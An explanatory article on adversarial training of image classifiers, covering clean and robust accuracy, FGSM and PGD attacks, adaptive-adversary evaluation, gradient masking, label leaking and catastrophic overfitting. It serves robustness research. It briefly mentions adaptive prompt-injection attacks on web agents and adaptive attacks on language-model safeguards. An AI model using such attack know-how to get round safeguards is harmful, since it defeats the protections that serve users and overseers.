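# Adversarial training, clean accuracy and robustness tests against adaptive adversaries

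## What are adversarial training and clean accuracy?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to give correct answers on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes. During training, an attack algorithm alters each input in the most harmful way it can find, and the model learns from the altered input with its correct label. Clean accuracy, also called benign, natural or standard accuracy, is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that a model gets right. Adversarial training usually lowers it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that adversarially trained models had clean accuracy 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark, than ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture.

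Researchers developed most of the method on image classifiers, which take in a grid of pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. Two widely used sets of test images are MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs of ten kinds of object.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of attack. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label the attacker chose beforehand.

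Researchers use a threat model to state what an attacker knows and wants, what the attacker may change, and by how much. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a claim of robustness without a threat model is either impossible to falsify or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for a different one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, similarly classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

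For images, the usual limit on the attacker's changes is a number called epsilon (ε), measured in the maximum norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single coordinate. The attacker may therefore alter every pixel value at once, as long as no value moves by more than ε. The permitted inputs form a box centred on the original, called the epsilon ball. On CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255, which means that each of a pixel's three colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most eight levels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use this budget in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and explain that researchers choose such budgets so that the true label stays the same. A much larger budget would make the task meaningless, because an attacker who can move every pixel value by half the brightness range can turn any photograph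 into a plain grey square.

The epsilon ball is convenient but fairly artificial. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it matches real threats poorly. In malware detection, for instance, the size of the change hardly matters, but the attacker has to preserve the program's malicious behaviour. They defend the ball by arguing that it is precise, and that a model which fails against such tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones.

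The main division in attackers' knowledge is between white-box and black-box access. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how the output responds to every pixel. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must either send queries to the model or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it carries over. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in both ways, using the same seven-step method. The network was 86.0% accurate against attacks computed on an ordinarily trained copy, but only 50.0% accurate against attacks computed on the network itself. Resistance to a white-box attacker implies resistance to a black-box attacker with the same budget, but the reverse does not hold.

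### A worked example with three numbers

A model small enough to check by hand shows why small changes to an input can have a large effect. Suppose the model multiplies three input numbers by the weights (1, −2, 0.5), adds the results, and outputs the label "positive" when the total is above zero. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.2), whose correct label is "positive", scores 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the model labels it correctly.

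Now suppose an attacker can change each number by at most 0.1. To lower the score the most, the attacker moves every number against the sign of its weight, so the first goes down, the second goes up and the third goes down, which gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35, from 0.2 to −0.15, and the label flips.

An attacker who can change each input value by up to ε can shift a linear model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and that sum gains a term with every extra input value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) bases its explanation of adversarial examples on this observation. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so with ε = 8/255 the score can shift by about 96 times the average absolute weight, although no pixel value moves by more than about 3% of its range. In the paper's test of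 a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, a much larger ε of 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Researchers disagree about how far the argument applies to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues held that such networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test of that assumption, in which ordinary inputs and their attacked versions did not lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, and the function bent more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear model but only a guide to intuition for a deep network.

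### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training puts the attacker inside that average. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

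Here θ is the model's weights, x an input, y its correct label, δ the change and L the loss. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for each input, the permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is the defender's problem of finding the weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every input, no permitted change could cause an error. The formula's appeal is this guarantee, which depends on solving the inner problem properly.

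One training step on the three-number model goes as follows.

1. Start from the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) with its label "positive". With the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the loss at this point is about 0.60.
2. Run the attack. It returns (0.4, 0.3, 0.1).
3. Compute the loss on the altered input, keeping the original label. It is about 0.77.
4. Move the weights a little in the direction that lowers this second loss. With a step size of 1 they become roughly (1.21, −1.84, 0.55).

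The update raises the clean score from 0.2 to 0.35 and the worst score an attacker can force from −0.15 to −0.01. A second round, with the attack rerun against the new weights, raises the worst score to 0.12, so no permitted change can flip the label any more. Real training repeats this on batches of images over many passes through the data, rerunning the attack each time because the weights have changed.

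Step 4 treats the altered input as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the function is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues used the shortcut anyway, and the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

In one variant of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues minimised an equal mixture of the loss on the clean input and the loss on the altered one. On MNIST, this cut one type of network's error rate under their own attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also slightly reduced the error on clean digits, a result seldom seen in later work on harder images.

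### FGSM and PGD

The inner maximum takes one line of arithmetic in the linear model, but nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network of useful size, so training uses an attack that approximates it. Two such attacks are common in the literature. Both use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

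$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

It keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every coordinate by the full budget. On the three-number model, this produces the attack worked out above. In a deep network, the gradient at the starting point may describe the function poorly a distance ε away, so one long step can miss the worst point by a wide margin.

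Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. It starts from a random point inside the epsilon ball, computes the gradient there, and moves each coordinate by a small fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a coordinate has left the permitted range, PGD clips it back to the edge. It then repeats the process from the new point. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two brightness levels each and an epsilon of eight levels.

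PGD can still stop at a local maximum of the loss and miss a higher one elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a far higher loss that PGD had not found.

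Both methods rely on a second approximation. A defender cares whether the label is wrong, but that yes-or-no outcome has no useful gradient, so training and attack both use a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists this substitution among the known reasons why attacks overestimate robustness.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

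Anyone with a labelled test set can measure clean accuracy without an attacker. A language model writes text and has no single correct label to return, so the equivalent measure is the share of ordinary tasks it completes and of harmless requests it does not refuse. A model that refused every request would resist every attempt to extract something harmful, but it would be useless for ordinary tasks.

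Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model permits. An input counts as an error if any change within the epsilon ball makes the model misclassify it.

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. It adds up to 100% with robust accuracy only under particular conventions. Some papers count attempts on all inputs, and others leave out inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. For a model with 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under attack, the untargeted success rate is 54.2% if all inputs count and 47.5% if those errors are left out. In a targeted attack, an input that gets a wrong label other than the attacker's target counts as a failed attempt, though the model has still made an error.

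Those two accuracies belong to the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which they tested at a budget of eight brightness levels with several white-box attacks:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The last three rows use the same weights and budget and differ only in how well the attack searches, so at most one of those figures can be the network's robust accuracy, and probably none is. If an attack finds a harmful change, the network is not robust on that input, but an attack can also miss a harmful change that exists. Accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

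The same is true of the three-number model. An attacker who moved each coordinate up or down by 0.1 at random would choose among eight altered inputs, only two of which flip the label. The attack would therefore fail three times in four, even though the model can be fooled on this input.

Combining attacks gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on a released version of the same network. Individually, the attacks left accuracies between 44.28% and 53.10%. Counting an input as lost if any of the four succeeded lowered the figure to 44.04%, because the attacks had succeeded on somewhat different images. How far such a figure exceeds the true robust accuracy depends on the attacks, particularly on whether someone designed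 them to target this defence.

Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that computing it in an epsilon ball is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no harmful change exists around certain inputs. This bound is often far below the true robust accuracy for networks trained without certification. RobustBench ranks models by the upper bound alone.

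## How does an adaptive defender differ from an adaptive adversary?

An adaptive defender changes the model, or the way it responds, after seeing an attack. An adaptive adversary designs or re-optimises the attack after the defender has settled on a defence, knowing how that defence works. Papers call both "adaptive", and both kinds of test measure accuracy under attack, so their results are easy to confuse.

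*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as "one that is constructed after a defense has been completely specified". The adversary may use any knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive, and the new version needs a new attack. The paper compares the final adaptive attack to test data in ordinary machine learning, which stop being a fair measure once a developer has tuned the model on them.

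Carlini and colleagues describe adaptive adversaries as "adapted to the specific details of the defense". Running even the strongest published attacks with their default settings does not meet this standard, because their developers tuned them on earlier defences.

An adversary can be adaptive without white-box access. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that operate web pages. Its adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules and may query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, but has no access to weights or gradients. Its non-adaptive attacker does not know the defence and uses the same default pop-up each time. A white-box attack can also be non-adaptive. Someone who runs PGD with standard settings has the model's weights, but may overlook the part of the defence that makes the model's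 gradients useless.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The assumption that the adversary knows the defence comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on keeping its tables, code books and devices secret, and that these could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. His reason was that many people in an army have to hold this material, so any engagement might expose it. The requirement did not cover the key, which had to be something the correspondents could remember without notes and change at will.

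Carlini and colleagues apply this distinction to machine learning, allowing a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and the adversary cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn anew for each prediction qualify, provided the adversary knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an adversary can recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one. Athalye and colleagues add that when a threat model hides the weights, the adversary should still at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* and argue that the adversary's computing budget should not be artificially small.

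Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, despite the objection that many real attackers are. They argue that resisting such an attacker is a bare minimum and doesn't show how the defence will do later. They do accept that a defence's purpose should shape its test, so a spam filter whose model outsiders cannot reach needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system.

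### Three defences and two attacks

The order of moves can matter a lot, as this invented example shows. A defender can choose one of three defences, and an adversary one of two attacks. Each entry is the percentage of inputs the model still classifies correctly.

| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| D2 | 15 | 85 | 15 |
| D3 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
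| Highest in the column | 90 | 85 | |

A defender who considers only attack 1 picks D1 and reports 90% accuracy. That figure is correct for attack 1, but an adversary who studies D1 will switch to attack 2, which lowers the same model's accuracy to 10%.

A defender who must commit first and expects the adversary to respond should compare the lowest accuracy in each row. These are 10%, 15% and 55%, so the defender picks D3, the adversary responds with attack 2, and accuracy is 55%. On a leaderboard that used only attack 1, D3 would score 30 points lower than D1.

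A defender who always moves last can choose D1 against attack 1 or D2 against attack 2. An adversary who foresees this picks attack 2, because it leaves the defender with 85% rather than 90%. With the same three defences, a defender therefore gets 55% by moving first and 85% by moving last.

Moving last never hurts the defender in a game of this kind. Writing A(d, a) for the accuracy of defence d under attack a, the general rule is

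$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\, A(d,a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\max_{d}\, A(d,a)$$

On the left side of the inequality the defender commits first and the adversary responds, while on the right the order is reversed. The inequality holds because, for any defence d′ and attack a′, the lowest accuracy of d′ over all attacks is at most A(d′, a′), which is at most the highest accuracy that any defence achieves against a′. This is true of every pair, including the defence that maximises the first quantity and the attack that minimises the last. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues uses loss instead of accuracy, so the maximum and minimum swap places. Its minimum over weights is outside its maximum over alterations, so it describes a defender who moves first.

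The numbers from the example fall into a fixed order, 10 ≤ 55 ≤ 85 ≤ 90, and each corresponds to a different evaluation:

- 90 is the result of fitting a defence to one fixed attack and testing it on that attack.
- 85 is what a defender can count on who really does move last.
- 55 is the result of an adaptive test of the best defence to commit to in advance.
- 10 is the result of an adaptive test of the defence fitted to attack 1.

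Accuracy measured against a fixed attack is at least as high as accuracy against an adversary who always moves last, because the fixed attack may not be the adversary's best. An adaptive test also uses particular attacks, so it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues found this pattern in thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers adversarially trained a network against an attack they had designed for the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result, then built an attack that obtained usable gradients despite the encoding and reduced accuracy to 30%. An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy. The encoded network corresponds to D1 in the table and the plain network to D3.

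One of the table's two simplifications is that the adversary uses the same attack on every input, whereas a real adversary can pick the better attack for each image. D3 fails on 40% of inputs under attack 1 and on 45% under attack 2. If every image that fails under attack 1 also fails under attack 2, D3's accuracy stays at 55%, but if no image fails under both, it falls to 15%. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does.

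The table also leaves out random choices. *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (2020) distinguishes games in which the second player sees only the action that the first player drew from games in which the second player can see and respond to the first player's probabilities. Suppose the defender draws a defence at random for each input, using D3 fourteen times in fifteen and D2 once. If the adversary knows these probabilities but not the draw, average accuracy is 57% under either attack, two points better than D3 alone. An adversary who uses attack 1 on 40% of occasions can likewise limit any defender who sees only the probabilities to 57%. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, these two values are always equal when both sides may randomise, so the order of moves stops mattering. The order matters again if one side sees what the other has drawn. A defender who could identify each attack before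 responding would average 87% against this adversary.

### Leaders and followers

Game theorists call this kind of contest a Stackelberg game. One player, the leader, commits to a choice, and the other, the follower, observes it and responds. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) applies this game to machine learning. The defender leads by choosing the model's parameters, and the attacker follows by choosing how to transform the data. The defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that does best given that reply. Comparing the lowest figure in each row of the table is the same procedure.

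A neural network has too many possible settings to list in a table, so Naveiro and Ríos Insua search with gradients. Their gradient includes a term for how the attacker's best reply shifts as the defence changes. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this term is zero at the attacker's true optimum, so adversarial training can omit it, as Danskin's theorem allows. Naveiro and Ríos Insua also assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. Robust accuracy doesn't require this knowledge because it counts every error as a gain for the adversary.

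Papers differ on whether the defender or the adversary leads. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) notes that security models often make the defender the leader, on the assumption that attackers will observe defences and react. *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems* (2024) describes adversarial training with the adversary leading by crafting examples and the defender following by updating the model. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) also treats adversarial training as a Stackelberg game, but its leader minimises the payoff and its follower then maximises it, so the defender leads if the payoff is the model's loss.

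Much of this disagreement about who moves last comes from looking at different moments. Within a single training step, the defender updates the weights after the attack alters the input, so the defender moves last. After training, the weights no longer change, and anyone who obtains the model can run a new attack against it, so the adversary moves last in deployment.

### How often each side updates

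A defender who keeps updating after release can sometimes reverse the order of play. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that this order depends on how often each side adapts relative to the other. They study strategic classification, in which people change their own data to get a better decision from a model. For example, loan applicants may open credit cards to raise their credit scores.

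Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter as one example. If a filter stays in place for many months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past that particular filter, so the filter's operator leads and the spammers follow. The paper calls such an operator proactive. If the operator instead retrains the filter every couple of hours, while the spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers' results depend on the retrained filter and hardly at all on the one they saw when they wrote the emails. They do best by choosing emails that lead to the most favourable retrained filter, so the spammers lead and the operator, whom the paper calls reactive, follows.

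They also cite a case from ride-sharing, where drivers sometimes agreed to log off together, which raised prices, and then logged back on. The pricing algorithm adjusted faster than the drivers did, but the drivers could predict its response and exploited it.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that play settles at the equilibrium in which the slower side leads, provided that one side updates much faster than the other and people learn well enough that, on average, they come to do about as well as the best fixed choice. Their experiments are simulations with logistic regression, so they do not show how often real operators manage to become followers.

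By the inequality above, following is never worse than leading in a zero-sum game. Strategic classification is usually not zero-sum, because a loan applicant wants a high score and does not care whether the bank makes an error. In one linear regression model, Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides could prefer the people to lead. If the true relationship has strength 1 and people can shift their features by up to 2, their formula gives the decision-maker an avoidable loss of 0.40 when leading and 0.25 when following. The people's average predicted score also rises from 0.4 to 0.5 when they lead. They then shift their features by only 1, because a larger shift would make the retrained model give those features less weight. Both sides cannot benefit in this way when an adversary's aim is to cause errors.

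An adversary can usually adapt faster than a defender when the target is an image classifier. An adversary with access to the model only has to run an attack such as PGD on the images at hand, while the defender has to repeat adversarial training to produce a new version. A defender who retrains often is more likely to have the last move against attackers who adapt slowly, such as spammers who change their emails once a week.

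### Defenders who adapt before release

In adversarial training, the defender retrains the model on known attacks, possibly many times, and then releases it with fixed weights. All of the defender's adaptation happens before the adversary's final move, so the defender is a leader.

An adversarially trained model needs testing with attacks that someone designs or re-optimises after seeing the finished model. Rerunning the training attack on the final weights is not enough, because the search method stays the same. Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for training and testing is likely to overstate robustness. They say this applies even to the strongest known attack for the threat model, because it is probably no longer the strongest against a model trained to resist it.

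### Defenders who update after new attacks appear

Operators of spam filters, malware detectors and language-model safeguards often keep changing them after release. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) motivates such updates by noting that an attacker can revise a prompt after each failed attempt, while an unchanging defence retains nothing from the attempts it has blocked or let through. Updating can correct this imbalance, but replaying the attack that prompted an update shows only that the update fixed the old problem. A proper test needs a new adaptive attack against every updated version.

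It also needs to count the time before each update. In the earlier example, suppose that a defender uses D1 when attack 2 appears and takes seven days to replace it with D2. If the adversary keeps using attack 2, accuracy over a 30-day month is 10% for seven days and 85% for 23 days, an average of about 67%. But if the adversary returns to attack 1 as soon as D2 is in place, accuracy is then only 15%. If the adversary kept switching after each update, accuracy would stay between 10% and 15% all month, far below the 55% available from choosing D3 and keeping it. An updated model therefore has to be tested against old attacks as well as new ones.

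An adversary who knows that the defender learns from attacks can choose attacks to influence what the defender learns. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) criticises algorithms that find a good security strategy by observing an attacker's responses, because they assume that the attacker responds truthfully. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) describes how a follower can give fake responses so that the leader learns a distorted strategy. Both are theoretical studies of security games and do not test neural networks, but they show why a test of an updated defence should include an adversary who plans over several rounds and will accept a poor result in one round to gain more later.

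### Defenders who adapt to each input

Some defences do extra computation on each input, or batch of inputs, before giving an answer. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, divide them into methods that try to clean the input before classifying it and methods that adjust the model's parameters or internal activations. Because this happens after the altered input arrives, the defender seems to move last.

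That is true only in a limited sense, because the defender has to choose the adaptation procedure in advance and the adversary can study it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, set out the game for a model that retrains itself on the inputs it has to classify:

1. The defender trains an initial model on clean, labelled data.
2. The attacker receives a clean test set, the initial model and the retraining procedure, and alters the test inputs within the permitted budget.
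3. The defender receives the altered inputs without their labels and retrains the model on them.
4. A referee measures the retrained model's accuracy on those same inputs.

The attacker never sees the final model, but can roughly predict it by running the retraining procedure on candidate inputs. The attacker cannot predict any private randomness in the procedure. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) specifies that the defender draws this randomness only after the attacker has chosen its inputs.

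Suppose a defence examines each input, guesses which attack produced it, and uses D1 against attack 1 and D2 against attack 2. If every guess is correct, its accuracy is at least 85%, according to the payoff table. But an adversary who knows the guessing rule can look for a third attack that targets the rule and D1 together, by changing attack 2 so that the rule mistakes it for attack 1. The defence would then use D1, and accuracy could be as low as 10%.

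A test of such a defence must therefore attack the complete procedure, including the adaptation. Croce and colleagues did this for nine published defences and in every case measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. Four of the defences were less robust than their underlying models with the adaptation switched off. The extra computation also made predictions between two and 518 times slower.

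Adapting to each input may still help despite results like these. Chen and colleagues broke earlier defences that retrained on test inputs, but also built their own by combining this kind of retraining with adversarial training. Against their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, it reached 53.53% accuracy, compared with 41.06% for adversarial training alone, although they caution that it requires a lot of computation. They also proved that in one theoretical setting, a model that retrains on the test inputs can achieve meaningful robustness when no fixed model can.

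## Why does a defence trained against one fixed attack look more robust than it is?

Mądry and colleagues measured a larger gap in a real defence than in the invented one, which kept 90% accuracy against one attack and 10% against another. They trained a wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of eight brightness levels. The figures give each version's accuracy on the 10,000 test images, in percent.

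| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ordinary images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| On PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

PGD fooled the FGSM-trained network on virtually every test image, even though that network did far better than the PGD-trained one when tested only with FGSM. Compared with ordinary training, FGSM training lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points and did not improve accuracy under PGD. The pattern was the same in a network with layers a tenth as wide, which after FGSM training was 87.4% accurate on clean images, 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

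### Defeating the attack procedure

Adversarial training is supposed to lower the loss at the worst point in the epsilon ball, but in practice it lowers the loss at whatever point the attack returns. If A(x) is that point, then

$$L(\theta, A(x), y)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Training can reduce the left side in two ways. The model can become correct throughout the ball, which lowers both sides, or its function can change shape so that the attack returns harmless points, which lowers only the left side. The training loss doesn't distinguish between the two. FGSM is especially easy to defeat in the second way because it relies entirely on the gradient at a single point.

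### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network misclassified 9.7% of clean images but only 4.9% of attacked ones. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged. The higher score on attacked images therefore means that FGSM corrected more errors than it caused. It corrected about half or more of the network's errors on clean images.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found the same effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained network was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% accurate under FGSM, depending on the budget. FGSM computes its gradient from the true label, so the direction of its step depends on that label. Kurakin and colleagues believe a single step is so simple and predictable that the network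 learns to recognise it and infer the label.

A variation on the three-number model shows how this can happen. Suppose that clean inputs have one decimal place and that an attacker may change each number by up to 0.03. FGSM lowers the first number of a "positive" input, so 0.5 becomes 0.47, and raises the first number of a "negative" input, so 0.2 becomes 0.23. Suppose we then add a rule that makes the model output "positive" if the second decimal of the first number is 7 and "negative" if it is 3. The rule doesn't change the model's output or gradient at clean inputs, so clean accuracy stays the same and FGSM makes the same changes as before. The model now classifies every FGSM example correctly, including those whose clean versions it gets wrong, so its accuracy under FGSM is 100%. But an attacker who moves the first number by 0.03 in the opposite direction makes the model wrong every time,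 so its robust accuracy is zero.

Label leaking can also be too slight to notice. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an adversarially trained MNIST classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues, they found leaked labels on at most 79 of 10,000 test digits. The attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected at that budget, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy and did not reveal the leak.

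Kurakin and colleagues got rid of the effect by switching to a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class to which the model gives the lowest probability, without using the true label. This may not always be enough, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels. It suggests that after one-step training, a small step in the attack's direction can lower the loss.

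Even with the leak removed, the ImageNet network was not robust. After training with the one-step least-likely-class attack, it was about 74% accurate against that attack when each pixel could change by up to 16 brightness levels. When the same attack took many small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network. Against an iterated version of FGSM, the trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 23.2% compared with 25.9%.

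### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack even though adversarial perturbations still exist. The loss may be flat around the input, so the gradient gives no direction, or it may curve so sharply that the gradient at the input points the wrong way a short distance away.

One sign of masking is that an attack does more damage when the attacker knows less about the network. Mądry and colleagues also attacked the wide FGSM-trained network with FGSM examples computed on an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 53.7%, far below the 95.1% it kept when the attack used its own gradients. The PGD-trained network, as expected, was damaged far less by examples computed on another network than by examples computed on itself. A white-box attacker can also use examples from another network, so the FGSM-trained network's robust accuracy could not have been 95.1%.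 *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports a finding that the apparent robustness from one-step training came mainly from masking.

Training with a stronger attack does not always prevent it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an MNIST network with PGD under the maximum norm at ε = 0.3, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Its first layer learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, by computing

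$$z=\max\big(0,\;\alpha(x-0.3)\big)$$

with α a positive constant. Most MNIST pixels are black, with x = 0. An attacker who can raise each of them to at most 0.3 leaves z at zero, so the threshold gives genuine protection within the budget used in training.

The attacker's budget can also be measured in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an L2 budget of 2, an attacker can turn four black pixels completely white, and each then produces z = 0.7α. But the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so it gives PGD no direction in which to change these pixels. The network kept high accuracy against gradient-based L2 attacks but failed against attacks that use only the model's decisions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own MNIST network. PGD found no adversarial examples even with an L2 budget of 4.5, which is large enough to change the digit's true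 label, but a decision-based attack showed that the network was much more fragile than the PGD result suggested. It was still more robust to L2 attacks than an ordinary network.

Tramèr and Boneh then trained MNIST networks with gradient-based attacks in the maximum norm, the L2 norm and the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. These networks also learned thresholds, and their accuracy was only about 50% when the tests included gradient-free attacks. The network trained only under the maximum norm had a lower loss against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, even though it was far less robust to L1 and L2 attacks. This suggests that masking gradients reduced the training loss more than becoming robust did here, and that the L1 and L2 networks became robust because their training failed to find the masking solution. Tramèr and Boneh suggest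 training on gradient-free attacks or using certified methods instead, but both require a lot of computation.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with FGSM can be fairly robust for several epochs, or passes through the training data, and then lose nearly all of that robustness at once. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free* (2020) and defined it as a sudden drop to 0% in accuracy under PGD on the training data. In a CIFAR-10 run described in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed on the test images around epoch 13, while accuracy under FGSM jumped on both the training and the test images.

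In ordinary overfitting, a model fits its training images too closely and does worse on new ones. Here the network had overfitted to the attack, so testing it on new images attacked with FGSM did not reveal the problem.

Wong and colleagues found that small changes to the FGSM step decided whether training failed. They tested each CIFAR-10 network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points:

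| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random point in the ball | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point in the ball | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point in the ball | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Both failures in the table come from training on a very restricted set of changes, which suggests that training examples have to cover the whole epsilon ball. FGSM from the clean image moves each coordinate by the full ε or, where the gradient is zero, not at all, so the network never sees anything in between. A step of 2ε from a random start always reaches or passes the edge of the ball, and clipping puts it exactly on the edge. By contrast, a step of 1.25ε from a uniformly random start leaves about three in eight coordinates short of the edge.

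*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking instead. The two explanations are compatible, since training only on the edge of the ball leaves the network's behaviour inside it unconstrained. Neither explanation seems conclusive. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several remedies, including larger random starting changes, starting changes carried over from earlier epochs, and a penalty that keeps the gradients at clean and attacked images similar. It concludes that the developers of these remedies had not adequately explained the mechanism. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to compare how well other methods overcome catastrophic overfitting.

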